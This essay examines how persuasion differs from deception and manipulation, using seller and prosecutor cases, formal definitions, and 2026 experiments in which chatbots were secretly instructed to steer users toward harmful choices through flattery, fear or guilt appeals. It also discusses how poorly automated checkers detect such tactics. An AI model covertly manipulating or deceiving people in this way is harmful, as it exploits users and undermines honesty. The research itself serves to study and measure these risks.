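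In the paper's own model, two people's judgement of a claim depends partly on a background assumption, such as the reliability of a source. The paper concludes that narrowing their initial disagreement about the assumption guarantees a proportional narrowing of their disagreement about the claim after they see the evidence, which is too strong. If their credences in the assumption are 0.9 and 0.5, evidence that favours it by 9 to 1 brings them to about 0.99 and 0.90, a gap of 0.09. If they had started closer together, at 0.3 and 0.1, they would have ended at 0.79 and 0.50, a gap of 0.29. The conclusion is safer if only one person moves towards the other, since the gap then shrinks, though not necessarily in proportion. But when a speaker concedes a point, the speaker is the one who moves. To persuade the listener, the concession must also change something the listener believes, perhaps about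 whether the speaker is fair-minded.

The paper tests the idea on 3,051 debates from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. A language model labelled the strategies in the replies, and a regression estimated how each was related to success. Positive estimates mean the strategy went with more changed minds.

| Strategy | Coefficient |
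|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 |
| Deflecting and diverting attention | −0.48 |

These results fit the idea that persuaders should first find common ground, but they are only correlations. The analysis doesn't control for the topic or the length of replies, and people may concede more readily when a discussion is already going well. The label for reasoning and evidence may also include replies that only mentioned evidence, so the negative coefficient is a poor reason to stop giving evidence.

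Even if concessions change people's minds, those people may not be updating rationally. A concession is evidence of honesty only if honest speakers are more likely to make one. The frank car salesman meets this condition if his frankness loses him some sales. But if an honest salesman and a crook would both say "I completely understand your worry", the remark shouldn't change how much the buyer trusts the seller. If the buyer becomes more trusting anyway, the seller has influenced him in a way that the model of a rational listener doesn't include.

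Tests on language models raise a similar question about what moved the listener. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) built games based on Bayesian persuasion in which one model tried to change another's stance on a claim. Stances were measured from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The best persuader they tested, DeepSeek-R1, gained an average of 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 over three. After they trained a small model (3 billion parameters) by rewarding successful persuasion, its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38.

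The judge sees which investigation the prosecutor has chosen, whereas the receiving model gets a message without knowing how the sender decides what to say. For a rational receiver, that is closer to cheap talk than to commitment. The gains also depended heavily on the receiver. In one round, DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama 3.1 8B by 0.23 points and Mistral 7B by 1.48. Cheng and You accept that the receivers were not perfectly rational, and that language can change beliefs or preferences in ways their framework doesn't capture. We can't tell from the average gain alone how far the receivers were from rational, because a stance on a seven-point scale is a choice, like the judge's verdict, and the prosecutor raises the conviction rate from 0 to 60 per cent without changing the judge's average credence.

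## How persuasion differs from deception

The prosecutor who designs his own investigation never tells the judge anything false, so he doesn't lie to her. He may still deceive her, because people can deceive with true statements. People can also lie without deceiving anyone.

### Lying

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie by the accepted meaning of the words, regardless of what the speaker wants or what the listener will make of them. Suppose a speaker knows the true state of the world, θ, and sends a message that means "the state is one of those in this set". The message is a lie if θ is outside the set, true if θ is inside it, and the whole truth if θ is the only member. If the pass mark in an exam is 30, a student who scored 31 tells the truth, but not the whole truth, by saying "I passed". She lies if she says "I got 40".

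The traditional philosophical definition of lying, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is making a statement one believes to be false to another person, with the intention that the other person believe it. The added requirement of intention excludes irony and jokes, which Sobel's definition usually counts as lies. Under both definitions, a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. The statement may even turn out to be true. In Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner makes up a claim that his comrade is hiding in the local cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there. By the traditional definition the prisoner lied to his interrogators, but he didn't deceive them about where to look.

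Sobel cites an experiment by Coleman and Kay, who asked people to judge eight stories. The stories varied in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether she meant to deceive. All three affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most.

### Deceiving

Whether someone has deceived another person depends on what that person ends up believing. By the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This doesn't require a statement. In an example from Kant, someone packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief. People can also deceive by saying something true, which philosophers call paltering. For example, when John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, she replies that he has had mononucleosis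 for a fortnight. This is true, but she went out with him last night. If John concludes that she hasn't seen her ex-boyfriend, Mary has deceived him without lying.

Sobel instead compares a message with the others that the sender could have sent. Write µ(· | m) for the listener's credences after message m. The message m is deceptive in state θ if there is another available message n, which would leave the listener with some credence in θ, and a number p from 0 up to but not including 1, such that

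µ(· | m) = p × µ(· | n) + (1 − p) × ρ

where ρ is a set of credences that gives the truth no chance at all. In words, m produces a diluted version of the beliefs that n would have produced, and what dilutes them is completely wrong. If there are only two possible states, m is deceptive whenever another message would have left the listener with more credence in the true one. A listener who ignores every message can't be deceived. Sobel describes deception informally as deliberate, but the formula contains no intention.

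Sahbane and colleagues use a third definition, for their causal games. A signaller deceives a target about a claim if he intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the claim, and the signaller doesn't believe it. The intention here is to cause the decision, and the counterfactual test determines whether the signaller has that intention. They also define belief by behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false.

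| Definition | Intention | Falsity | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie (Sobel) | Not required | Speaker believes the statement is false | Not required |
| Lie (traditional) | That the listener believe the statement | Speaker believes the statement is false | Not required |
| Deception (traditional) | To cause the false belief | Listener's belief is false | Required |
| Deception (Sobel) | Not required | Listener's belief is less accurate than another message would have made it | Required, as the sender predicts it |
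| Deception (causal game) | To cause the listener's decision | Listener's belief is false | Required |

### Showing one report out of two

In case 5 the seller has a favourable report and an unfavourable one, and shows the buyer only the favourable one. Suppose the gearbox is unsound and she knows it. If the inspectors err independently, the two reports cancel out, so a trusting buyer who saw both would still put the probability that the gearbox is sound at 0.5. Seeing only the favourable report raises his estimate to 0.8.

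A standard measure of a belief's accuracy is the natural logarithm of the credence it gives to the truth. Certainty of the truth scores 0, and less credence in the truth gives a lower score.

| Seller shows | Credence that it is sound | Accuracy if unsound | Accuracy if sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable report only | 0.8 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| Both reports, or neither | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Unfavourable report only | 0.2 | −0.22 | −1.61 |

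The seller does not lie, but she deceives the buyer by Sobel's test. His credence in the truth is 0.2, whereas both reports would have left it at 0.5, so the equation holds with p = 0.4. She also deceives him by the traditional definition if a credence of 0.8 counts as belief.

Sobel's test is very demanding, though. Under it, showing both reports is also deceptive, because the unfavourable one alone would have left the buyer closer to the truth. That verdict is tolerable if the seller knows that the gearbox is faulty, since she is still hiding something. It would be absurd if she knew only what the reports say and had handed over both.

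For that seller, a better standard is her own credence, which is 0.5. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, measure deception by the gap between what the receiver expects after the message and what the sender expects. Showing both reports leaves no gap, while showing either report alone leaves a gap of 0.3, whether or not the gearbox is sound. The traditional definition is harder to apply to her, because she doesn't believe that the gearbox is unsound. The philosopher Thomas Carson's revision requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim she conveys, so it covers her if the gearbox is faulty.

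Suppose now that she has only the unfavourable report and says nothing. The buyer's belief stays at 0.5, when disclosure could have moved it to 0.2, so her silence is deceptive under Sobel's definition. If we compared his belief with his prior instead, silence would never be deceptive. Sobel rejects that baseline, partly because it can leave a sender with no way to avoid deceiving. Some philosophers would say that she has withheld information without deceiving him. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, takes a sensible middle position. Its coding rules count silence as concealment only if the agent knew the fact, the fact was material, and leaving it out would give the user a false understanding. A seller who stayed quiet after the buyer said "I assume it passed" would be concealing the result by that standard.

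### A buyer who expects the selection

Suppose the buyer knows that there were two independent inspections and that the seller will show him one favourable report if she has any. A sound car gets at least one favourable report with probability 1 − 0.2², or 0.96, and an unsound car with probability 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. If half of 100 cars are sound, 48 sound ones and 18 unsound ones would come with a favourable report. When he sees the report, his credence that the car is sound is therefore 48/66, or about 0.73.

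The buyer makes no mistake, and his credence stays at 0.5 on average because it falls to about 0.06 when the seller has nothing to show. But if this gearbox is unsound and she has one favourable and one unfavourable report, his accuracy is −1.30, compared with −0.69 if she had shown him both. He would now pay up to about 8,360, which is enough for a sale, whereas his limit would have stayed at 7,000 if he had seen both reports. This therefore still counts as deception under Sobel's test. The buyer would avoid being deceived if he knew that she always showed two favourable reports when she had them, because he could then infer from a single report that the other was unfavourable.

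The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* uses fireflies to explore whether a listener with correct expectations can be deceived. A firefly exploring an area assigns a credence of 1/3 to finding a mate, 1/6 to a predator and 1/2 to nothing. Mates flash, and predators imitate the flash. Once the species has adapted, a flash raises the firefly's credence in a mate to 2/3 and in a predator to 1/3. The essay first defines a deceptive signal as one that benefits the sender and lowers the logarithmic accuracy of the receiver's beliefs. By that definition the adapted fireflies are not deceived, since even a predator's flash raises their credence in a predator. The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis accept this conclusion.

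A reader of the essay replied with a better example. Someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to lie in any of four directions. Two-thirds of witnesses are helpful and the rest want to hinder the search. The object is to the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The searcher's credence in north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but his credence in south rises to 2/3, so he walks the wrong way. The witness has plainly deceived him, even though he is now more confident of the truth. This counts as deception under Sobel's test, because the answer "north" would have raised his credence in north to 2/3.

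The firefly case is harder to classify. Suppose a predator can only flash or stay dark, and the prey takes darkness to mean that nothing is there. The flash is then the more accurate of the two messages, so it is not deceptive under Sobel's test, even though the predator profits from the prey's increased hope of a mate. A definition that counted this case as deception would have to depend on which way the beliefs push the receiver's decision, as well as how much credence they give to the truth.

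### Forgery and exaggeration

The forged report in case 6 is a lie. If the buyer is trusting and the gearbox is unsound, it has the same effect on his belief as the selected report in case 5, raising his confidence that the gearbox is sound to 0.8 and lowering his accuracy to −1.61. If the gearbox is sound, the forgery makes his belief about it more accurate, but the seller has still deceived him about where the report came from. Here too, whether the buyer was deceived depends on which claim we ask about.

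In case 5 the buyer can defend himself by asking whether there is another report, and the seller must then disclose it, refuse to answer, or lie. In case 6 he has to check the report with the inspector. If he assumes that any seller would forge a report, he ignores hers, and she has lied without deceiving him about the gearbox. Advertisers who inflate their claims also lie without deceiving anyone when everyone discounts those claims.

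Penalties for lying and penalties for deception can have different effects. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, the available language describes the truth imperfectly. A job candidate's grades, for example, may overstate her ability. Heavier penalties for departing from the literal record reduce exaggeration, but they also lead her to pass on any errors in the grades. Heavier penalties for deception lead her to correct for those errors, so her report becomes more informative. It also becomes more exaggerated, but by a predictable amount that a rational employer can subtract.

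### The innocent defendant

When the prosecutor's investigation points to guilt, it raises the judge's credence in guilt from 0.3 to 0.5, and she convicts. If the defendant is innocent, her belief has become less accurate. But the law requires the prosecutor to report the result. If he can send no other message at that moment, there is nothing to compare the report with under Sobel's test, so he has not deceived her.

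Suppose, however, that he has privately learned that the defendant is innocent and is free to say so. If he did, the judge would believe him, because he has no reason to help the defendant, and her credence in guilt would fall to 0. Reporting only the investigation's result would then be deceptive, even though the report is the same as before.

The prosecutor did have other options when he chose the investigation. He didn't yet know who was innocent, so the options should be compared by their averages over all 100 defendants. With no investigation, the judge's average logarithmic accuracy is −0.61. The prosecutor's investigation improves it to −0.42, although her verdicts are no more accurate, and a fully revealing investigation would bring it to 0. He therefore gives her some information, but less than he could have. Since she knows which investigation he chose and why, it seems more accurate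 to say that he left her partly uninformed than that he deceived her.

### True data and a false cause

Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026), in *Causal Persuasion*, study a listener who, unlike the judge, doesn't know what kind of evidence she is missing. The sender can't falsify data, but chooses which variables to disclose and proposes a causal explanation of them. A naïve listener accepts any explanation that fits the data. A sophisticated listener accepts a causal claim only if it is part of every explanation that uses the disclosed variables and fits the data.

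In their example, an MBA has no effect on pay. Ability and social skills affect both pay and whether people take the degree, and job experience also affects pay. An employee knows that people with MBAs earn more, but suspects that this is because high earners choose to take them. A business school then publicises data on experience. Overall, experience is unrelated to having an MBA, but the two are related among people on the same pay. If high pay led people to take MBAs, experience would be correlated with having an MBA, because it is correlated with pay. It isn't, so the employee wrongly concludes from entirely accurate data that MBAs raise pay.

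Suppose an employee believes that an MBA would raise his pay, and his employer wants to talk him out of it. The employer discloses that ability affects both education and pay. But social skills also affect both, so MBAs and pay are still correlated among people of equal ability, and the employee keeps his belief. To remove it, the employer has to disclose every common cause. Burkovskaya and Starkov find that disclosing one or two well-chosen variables is often enough to convince someone of a causal link, but there is no limit to how many it may take to dispel that belief.

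If high pay really did cause people to take MBAs, selectively disclosing true data could not convince a sophisticated listener that MBAs cause high pay. But a sender can sometimes mislead a naïve listener, even one who starts with the right answer. The sender first disproves a different part of the listener's causal picture that really is mistaken, then offers a replacement that also reverses the part he had right.

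"Sophisticated" is too strong a word for this employee. He rules out reverse causation but never considers a common cause that nobody has shown him, which a working economist would ask about first. If the school's slogan claims that MBAs raise pay, the school does more than supply data, and it is lying if it knows the claim is false. But the deception doesn't depend on the slogan, because the employee would have reached the same conclusion from the data alone.

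### Whether deception is a kind of persuasion

Jones and Bergen classify deception as a kind of manipulation and manipulation as a kind of persuasion. They note that other researchers use "persuasion" only for open appeals to reason, which makes deception its opposite. They prefer the broad usage because a person or program told to change someone's mind will probably mix honest and dishonest methods, and because some methods, such as selecting facts, are hard to classify as honest or dishonest. Researchers can still need to separate persuasion from deception. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a paper on deception by language models, excludes "transparent persuasion" in its coding rules. Under these rules, a model can argue confidently for a position without being counted as deceptive, as long as it doesn't fabricate support or deliberately frame things in a misleading way.

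A persuader can deceive under the definitions based on knowledge, intention or effect, because none requires the new belief to be true. The forger in case 6 meets all three if she is sure the buyer will believe her. But some deception isn't persuasion, as with the thief who sees a packed bag and draws a false conclusion without anyone addressing him.

Deception can also leave a belief unchanged. In Sahbane and colleagues' game, weak and strong signallers both defend, so an opponent who sees a signaller defend still has a credence of 0.9 that he is strong. A weak signaller who defends still deceives the opponent by both Sobel's test and Sahbane and colleagues', because retreating would have revealed his weakness. Whether he also persuades the opponent depends on the baseline, since the opponent's credence hasn't changed but would have fallen to 0 after a retreat. It is therefore better to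 treat persuasion and deception as overlapping categories, where persuasion concerns whether a belief changed and deception concerns how accurate it is.

### Errors that nobody intended

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can deceive by accident. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul assumes she means C. S. Lewis. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count causing an unintended false belief like Paul's as deception. Many others, including Carson, say Steffi only misled him.

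AI researchers also disagree about whether deception requires intent. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. It draws on a psychological definition that covers attempts "whether successful or not", whereas the traditional philosophical definition requires success. *AI Deception* (2025) counts a system as deceptive, regardless of intent, if its signals induce false beliefs and lead people to act in ways that benefit the system.

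Suppose a car dealer's chatbot tells a buyer that a car's gearbox is new. The chatbot has made this up, as language models sometimes do, but the buyer believes it and buys the car. If the chatbot's objective is to sell cars, this is deception by the functional definition, but not by the one that requires a deliberate attempt to deceive. Jones and Bergen would call the false claim deception even if it didn't depend on the chatbot's incentives or instructions, although they concede that "misleading output" might be a better name in that case. They still use "deception" partly because experiments often can't show why a model produced a falsehood, and partly because accidental falsehoods also make people's sources of information less reliable.

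Counting errors as deception or persuasion puts a clerk who makes an honest mistake in the same category as a forger. *AgentDecept* shows that researchers can leave out many innocent errors without claiming to know a system's intentions. Its rules exclude failed tasks, honest uncertainty, and reliance on a false tool result that the model had no reason to doubt. A clerk who repeated a misprinted timetable would be excluded for the same reason as that model. But if a passenger had just shown her the correction, she would have a reason to doubt the timetable, whatever she intended.

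## How persuasion differs from manipulation

In case 7 the seller shows the buyer a true report, so she hasn't deceived him about the gearbox. But she has spent hours wearing him down, and many people would call that manipulation. Philosophers who contrast manipulation with persuasion usually start from the idea that persuasion gives people reasons.

### Giving reasons

Burnell and Reeve deny that an advertisement can persuade people without their knowing it, because persuasion works through reasons. This seems right for a jingle that makes a brand feel familiar. It is less clear for a woman who chooses a make of tyre because she read that it lasts longer, but has forgotten that she read this in an advertisement. The advertisement persuaded her without her knowing it, because it gave her a reason, and she has to be aware of that reason but not of its source.

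Burnell and Reeve also require good faith. A persuader tries to share reasons that he considers good for someone in the listener's position, even if he doesn't act on them himself. An old smoker can persuade a young one to quit, and a Labour voter can give someone of a different class sound reasons to vote Conservative. But he must be willing, in principle, to answer the listener's doubts and to admit his own. The forger in case 6 doesn't meet this requirement, and it is doubtful at best whether the seller in case 5, who holds back the unfavourable report, does.

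Barristers fit the requirement awkwardly, because they often don't believe in their client's case and would never tell the jury so. Burnell and Reeve think barristers can still act in good faith, presumably because a barrister can sincerely believe that a piece of evidence deserves the jury's attention. But he still conceals his doubts. It probably matters that the jury knows he is there to argue one side.

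Mitchell and Douglas's definition of rational persuasion, which McKenna quotes, is stricter. A rationally persuades B to adopt an attitude if

1. A brings it about that B adopts the attitude, which excludes failed attempts, such as the minister's when he told the union nothing new;
2. A does this only by giving B reasons for the attitude, which excludes threats and flattery;
3. B adopts the attitude because he recognises at least some of those reasons, which excludes the listener who comes to favour higher taxes through his own research;
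4. A intends all of this, which excludes the seller in case 4, who didn't know that the buyer could hear her.

The word "only" makes the definition very demanding. If the seller's friendly manner helped win the buyer over at all, she did not rationally persuade him, and few real conversations would qualify. The definition is also lax, because it doesn't require the reasons to be complete. The seller in case 5 gives the buyer a reason and he believes her because of it, so she can count as rationally persuading him while deceiving him.

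McKenna doubts that there is any sharp line between rational persuasion, which is commonly said to present facts and reasons, and persuasion that appeals to emotion or identity. A film about factory farming can give viewers moral reasons without stating them, and stating them would distract from the images. Even if the film doesn't count as rational persuasion, it can still produce a rational change of mind, because a viewer who is convinced by what he saw is no less rational than someone who read the same case as a numbered argument.

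Conversely, a plain, impersonal style that appears to lay out evidence impartially can disguise a very partial selection. McKenna says that a historian who picks facts that flatter a favourite figure may be engaging in rational persuasion but is clearly being manipulative. This is hard to reconcile with McKenna's own account, on which manipulation bypasses people's freedom and so isn't persuasion. It would be easier to keep the verdict on the historian and relax the account to allow that some manipulation is persuasion, because his readers do respond to reasons, and he manipulates them by choosing which reasons they get.

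### The marks of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues quote a definition by Daniel Susser and his co-authors, in which manipulation means influencing someone's decisions intentionally and covertly by exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. They also draw on a survey by the philosopher Robert Noggle, which groups accounts of manipulation into those based on bypassing reason, trickery and pressure. They add harm and whether the manipulator has an incentive to these features. All of these are common in manipulation, but each has counterexamples.

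Manipulation can be open, although Carroll and colleagues think it probably has to be hidden. They argue that someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if he meaningfully assents to it and coerced if he doesn't. But suppose a father sighs about spending Christmas alone whenever his daughter mentions travelling. She knows what he is doing, resents it, and stays at home. He has manipulated her, but he hasn't coerced her in Carroll and colleagues' sense of leaving someone only one acceptable option, because she could have gone and felt bad about it. Influence can also be hidden without being manipulative. Few people know how a weather app arrives at its forecast, but they believe it will rain because of the app.

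Whether an influence bypasses someone's reasoning is no more reliable as a test of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking, which may give a smoker no new information but don't seem clearly manipulative. Some manipulation also requires the target to reason well. The business school that publicises accurate data about MBAs relies on employees to rule out reverse causation and reach the wrong conclusion.

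Exploiting a weakness seems closer to what makes influence manipulative, but that depends on what counts as a weakness. The forger in case 6 exploits only the buyer's trust. If trust is a weakness, then so is most of what makes conversation useful. And a friend might wait until a bad cough has frightened a smoker before talking to him about cancer. The friend is taking advantage of the smoker's fear, but does so to get him to listen to reasons he should already have listened to.

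We can test harm and intent with four cases from Burnell and Reeve. In each, a smoker quits after a friend describes a surgeon's television lecture.

| What happened | Their verdict |
|---|---|
| The friend reports the lecture accurately | Persuasion |
| The friend misremembers the figures and exaggerates them by mistake | Persuasion |
| The friend exaggerates the figures on purpose, out of concern | Manipulation |
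| The friend is accurate, but the smoker mishears | Persuasion |

The deliberate exaggeration is manipulation even though the smoker is better off for it. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about organ-donor forms, where changing the default greatly increases registrations because people tend to leave it alone. Harm can't help us identify manipulation, even if all manipulation harms people by interfering with their autonomy. We would have to know that something is manipulation before we could say that it did this harm.

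The smoker's friend gains nothing either, so a definition that requires the manipulator to benefit would wrongly exclude him. An incentive to influence people is also not enough for manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that a program for teaching mathematics has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless without it.

Intent is a better way to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. The smoker hears the same false figures whether the friend exaggerated them by mistake or on purpose, but Burnell and Reeve suggest imagining how he would react on finding out which it was. He would probably forgive a bad memory but feel differently about a lie. The difference lies in how the friend intends to change the smoker's mind, since a friend who reports the lecture accurately may also intend to change it.

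Likelihood ratios give a rough way of combining some of these marks. Suppose the buyer assumes that a favourable report is four times as likely if the car is sound as it is if the car is faulty. If the seller will forge a report for any car, the true ratio is 1, and the report moves the buyer further than it should. If she has two reports and shows one favourable report whenever she can, the ratio is about 2.7, also below the 4 he assumes. Flattery has a ratio of 1 if she flatters everybody. Pictures of diseased lungs, by contrast, may bring a smoker's beliefs closer to what the evidence supports, if he knows the statistics but gives them too little weight.

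Manipulation isn't quite the same as knowingly moving someone further than the evidence would. If the smoker would have discounted accurate figures, his friend's deliberate exaggeration might leave him with an accurate idea of his risk. Burnell and Reeve would still call it manipulation, and the smoker might well agree.

### Hours of pressure

Case 7 has only some of the marks. The seller doesn't hide the pressure, but she intentionally exploits the buyer's tiredness. Whether she harms him depends on the price.

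What the buyer believes is separate from what he decides. The seller would have pressed him just as hard over a faulty car, so the pressure is no evidence about the gearbox. By assumption, the report raises his credence to 0.8 and would have done the same for a rested buyer, so she has persuaded him that the gearbox is probably sound. A strict reader of Mitchell and Douglas could object that if he read the report only because he was too tired to refuse, she didn't change his mind only by giving reasons. But people often respond sensibly to things they read because someone nagged them.

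Whether the pressure changed his decision depends on the price. At a credence of 0.8, the car is worth 8,800 to him, so he would have bought it at 8,400 without the pressure. If he agrees to 9,300 so that he can go home, he pays 500 more than he thinks the car is worth, and nothing in the report explains why. In that case, she has persuaded him about the gearbox but manipulated him into overpaying.

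If the price was 8,400 and the pressure made no difference, she may still have tried to manipulate him. Burnell and Reeve point out that we blame people for attempting manipulation even when it fails. The pressure could also have affected his belief less directly, because a tired buyer may forget to ask whether there is a second report, and in case 5 that question was his best defence.

### When the target recognises the attempt

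An attempt to influence people can still be manipulative when they recognise it. Otherwise, a seller could escape the charge by being blatant. People can recognise the attempt without knowing its aim or method. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people find out about the attempt, its aim and its method.

In the experiment, 488 people in the United States asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as taking high risks with their money. It could use tactics such as flattery and appeals to authority. After the third reply, 238 of the participants saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. The interface then labelled each manipulative reply and, on request, highlighted the wording and explained the tactic and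 the hidden aim. The other 250 talked to the same chatbot without any of this. The beliefs of those who got the warnings moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's goal.

Recognition therefore removed most of the effect. But the chatbot had the same instructions in both groups, so it may still have been manipulative towards the people who got the warnings. For many of them, it is natural to say that it tried to manipulate them and failed. Others may have been influenced despite the warnings. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people recognised manipulation without changing their behaviour, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. The daughter who stays at home for Christmas is in much the same position.

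A participant in an earlier round of interviews described having "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how." Someone in that position has reason to be wary but can't tell which parts of the advice to discount. The experiment doesn't show whether the full explanations solved this problem. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the warnings might have helped people judge its advice or made them distrust all of it. Testing the same warnings with an honest adviser would help to show which effect they had.

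Whether a person agreed to pressure matters more than whether he recognizes it. A man who hires a trainer to shame him into running has asked for the pressure, so it would be odd to call him a victim of it. The buyer in case 7 recognizes the pressure on him just as clearly, but he never asked for it.

### Inside or outside persuasion

Researchers disagree about whether manipulation is a kind of persuasion or an alternative to it. Jones and Bergen count it as persuasion, which they define as influence that appeals to a person's thinking in a way the person could in principle resist. Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues proposed a similar scheme in 2024. Susser and his co-authors use "persuasion" only for rational persuasion. McKenna excludes manipulation by using O'Keefe's requirement that the person being persuaded have some freedom, and Burnell and Reeve exclude it by requiring good faith.

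Whether manipulation counts as persuasion is partly a choice of words, since both sides can agree on everything the seller did. If the definition excludes manipulation, persuasion keeps its good name and "I only persuaded him" works as a defence, so anyone who rejects it has to show that the speaker did something else. If the definition includes manipulation, the claim is no defence until the speaker explains how he did the persuading.

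Persuasion is easier to measure if manipulation counts as a form of it. An experimenter can record how far people's beliefs moved, call that persuasion, and then ask how much of it came from manipulative tactics. If manipulation is excluded, she has to classify the tactics before she knows whether she measured persuasion. When a conversation contains both a good argument and a guilt trip, she also has to work out how much of the change in belief each one caused.

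Sorting tactics is difficult even for people who study them. Two researchers on the DISARM project separately labelled 100 of the chatbot's replies. Their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. Smith and colleagues avoided the problem by having the chatbot choose its tactic before writing each reply, and taking the labels from its plan. Researchers can't use this method to study a salesman or another company's chatbot.

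The broad usage of "persuasion" is therefore better for research, and it loses little if people write "rational persuasion" when they mean the narrower kind. The definitions based on knowledge, intention and effect already fit the broad usage, because none of them requires persuasion to work by giving reasons. But under those definitions, some manipulation isn't persuasion. The buyer who pays 9,300 so he can go home has changed his decision but not his beliefs about the car, so the pressure manipulated him without persuading him of anything.

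### How often tactics appear and how much they change

Several experiments in 2026 measured manipulation by language models. The largest, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), separated the tactics a model used from the effects it had. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, which is made by their employer, Google. Their 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India each considered a question about public policy, an investment or a health supplement, and gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100.

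About a third of them then talked to the model while it secretly argued for one side, with instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Another third talked to the model when it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and had orders not to invent misinformation or deceive. The rest read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards everyone gave a view again and had a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. (The petitions and the organisations asking for donations were fictitious, as participants learned at the end.)

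A second language model checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, false promises and maligning an outside group. The percentages for people come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

| Public policy | Told to manipulate | Given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies containing a manipulative tactic | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
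| People who already leaned that way, or were neutral, and whose view strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| People who leaned the other way and changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Willing to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Willing to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |

(A view counted as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale.)

When the model was instructed to manipulate people, the share of its replies with a manipulative tactic more than tripled, but the instructions made almost no difference to what people believed or did. None of these differences in belief or behavior between the two groups who talked to the model was statistically significant. Both groups changed more than the people who read the cards on every measure except donations, where the difference could be chance.

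The results for the other subjects complicate this, because instructing the model to manipulate made a clear difference to how many people changed sides on supplements but not on investments. Among people who began by preferring the other supplement, 55 per cent changed sides when the model had instructions to manipulate, 41 per cent when it had only the goal, and 46 per cent after reading cards. The corresponding figures for investments were 65, 62 and 35 per cent.

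Manipulative tactics may not have caused the difference with supplements. Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy conversations. The model given only the goal was also told not to invent things, so the other model may have gained from making false claims. People discussing supplements rated the manipulative model as more knowledgeable, at 3.3 out of 5 against 2.8. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics doesn't consistently predict its success. The policy results support this, but without counts for the other subjects we can't tell how widely it holds.

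People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so where it maligned an outside group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. The guilt trips may have backfired, or the model may have used them mainly on people who were already resisting, in which case they could have helped a little and still been correlated with failure. Akbulut and colleagues treat these correlations as exploratory.

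The counts of tactics are rough. The checking model was right 95 per cent of the time on clear examples and 57 per cent on harder ones. On a small sample of the harder ones, experts agreed with the model more often than with laypeople, but their agreement with the model was only slightly better than chance (0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement). Still, the gap between 30.3 and 8.8 per cent is large enough that some of it is probably real.

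*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compared tactics with effects in everyday advice. Smith's team later adapted its chatbot from this experiment. OpenAI's GPT-4o advised 1,035 people in Britain and the United States on questions such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim that was bad for the user, in some it had one that was good for the user, and in the rest it had none. It also had a profile of the user in some conversations but not in others. People's ratings of a related belief moved by about 16 points out of 100 on average, counting moves in either direction.

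The team then had GPT-4o apply several existing tests for manipulation, deception and unethical persuasion to the transcripts. Most of the scores had almost no correlation with how much people's ratings changed (between −0.05 and 0.04), except for an overall rating of persuasiveness, at 0.14. Language models that read the conversation and directly predicted the person's new rating did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual change.

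Shen and colleagues accept that the tests may still do their intended job of identifying tactics. A manipulative tactic is still manipulative if it fools nobody, so a good test for such tactics needn't predict how many people they fool. But the result shows that counting suspicious phrases doesn't measure how much a company's chatbot changes people's minds. Shen and colleagues recommend auditing the effect on beliefs. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) similarly recommends auditing behaviour. In its experiment with 120 people, manipulative framing affected what participants did, and appeals to authority had the strongest and longest-lasting effects.

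Effects are a poor way to define manipulation. If a large enough change of mind counted as manipulation, the model in the policy conversations would have manipulated people about equally when 30 per cent of its replies contained a manipulative tactic and when 9 per cent did. The cards would often have manipulated people too. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed minds "persuasive efficacy" because both good and manipulative arguments can contribute to it.

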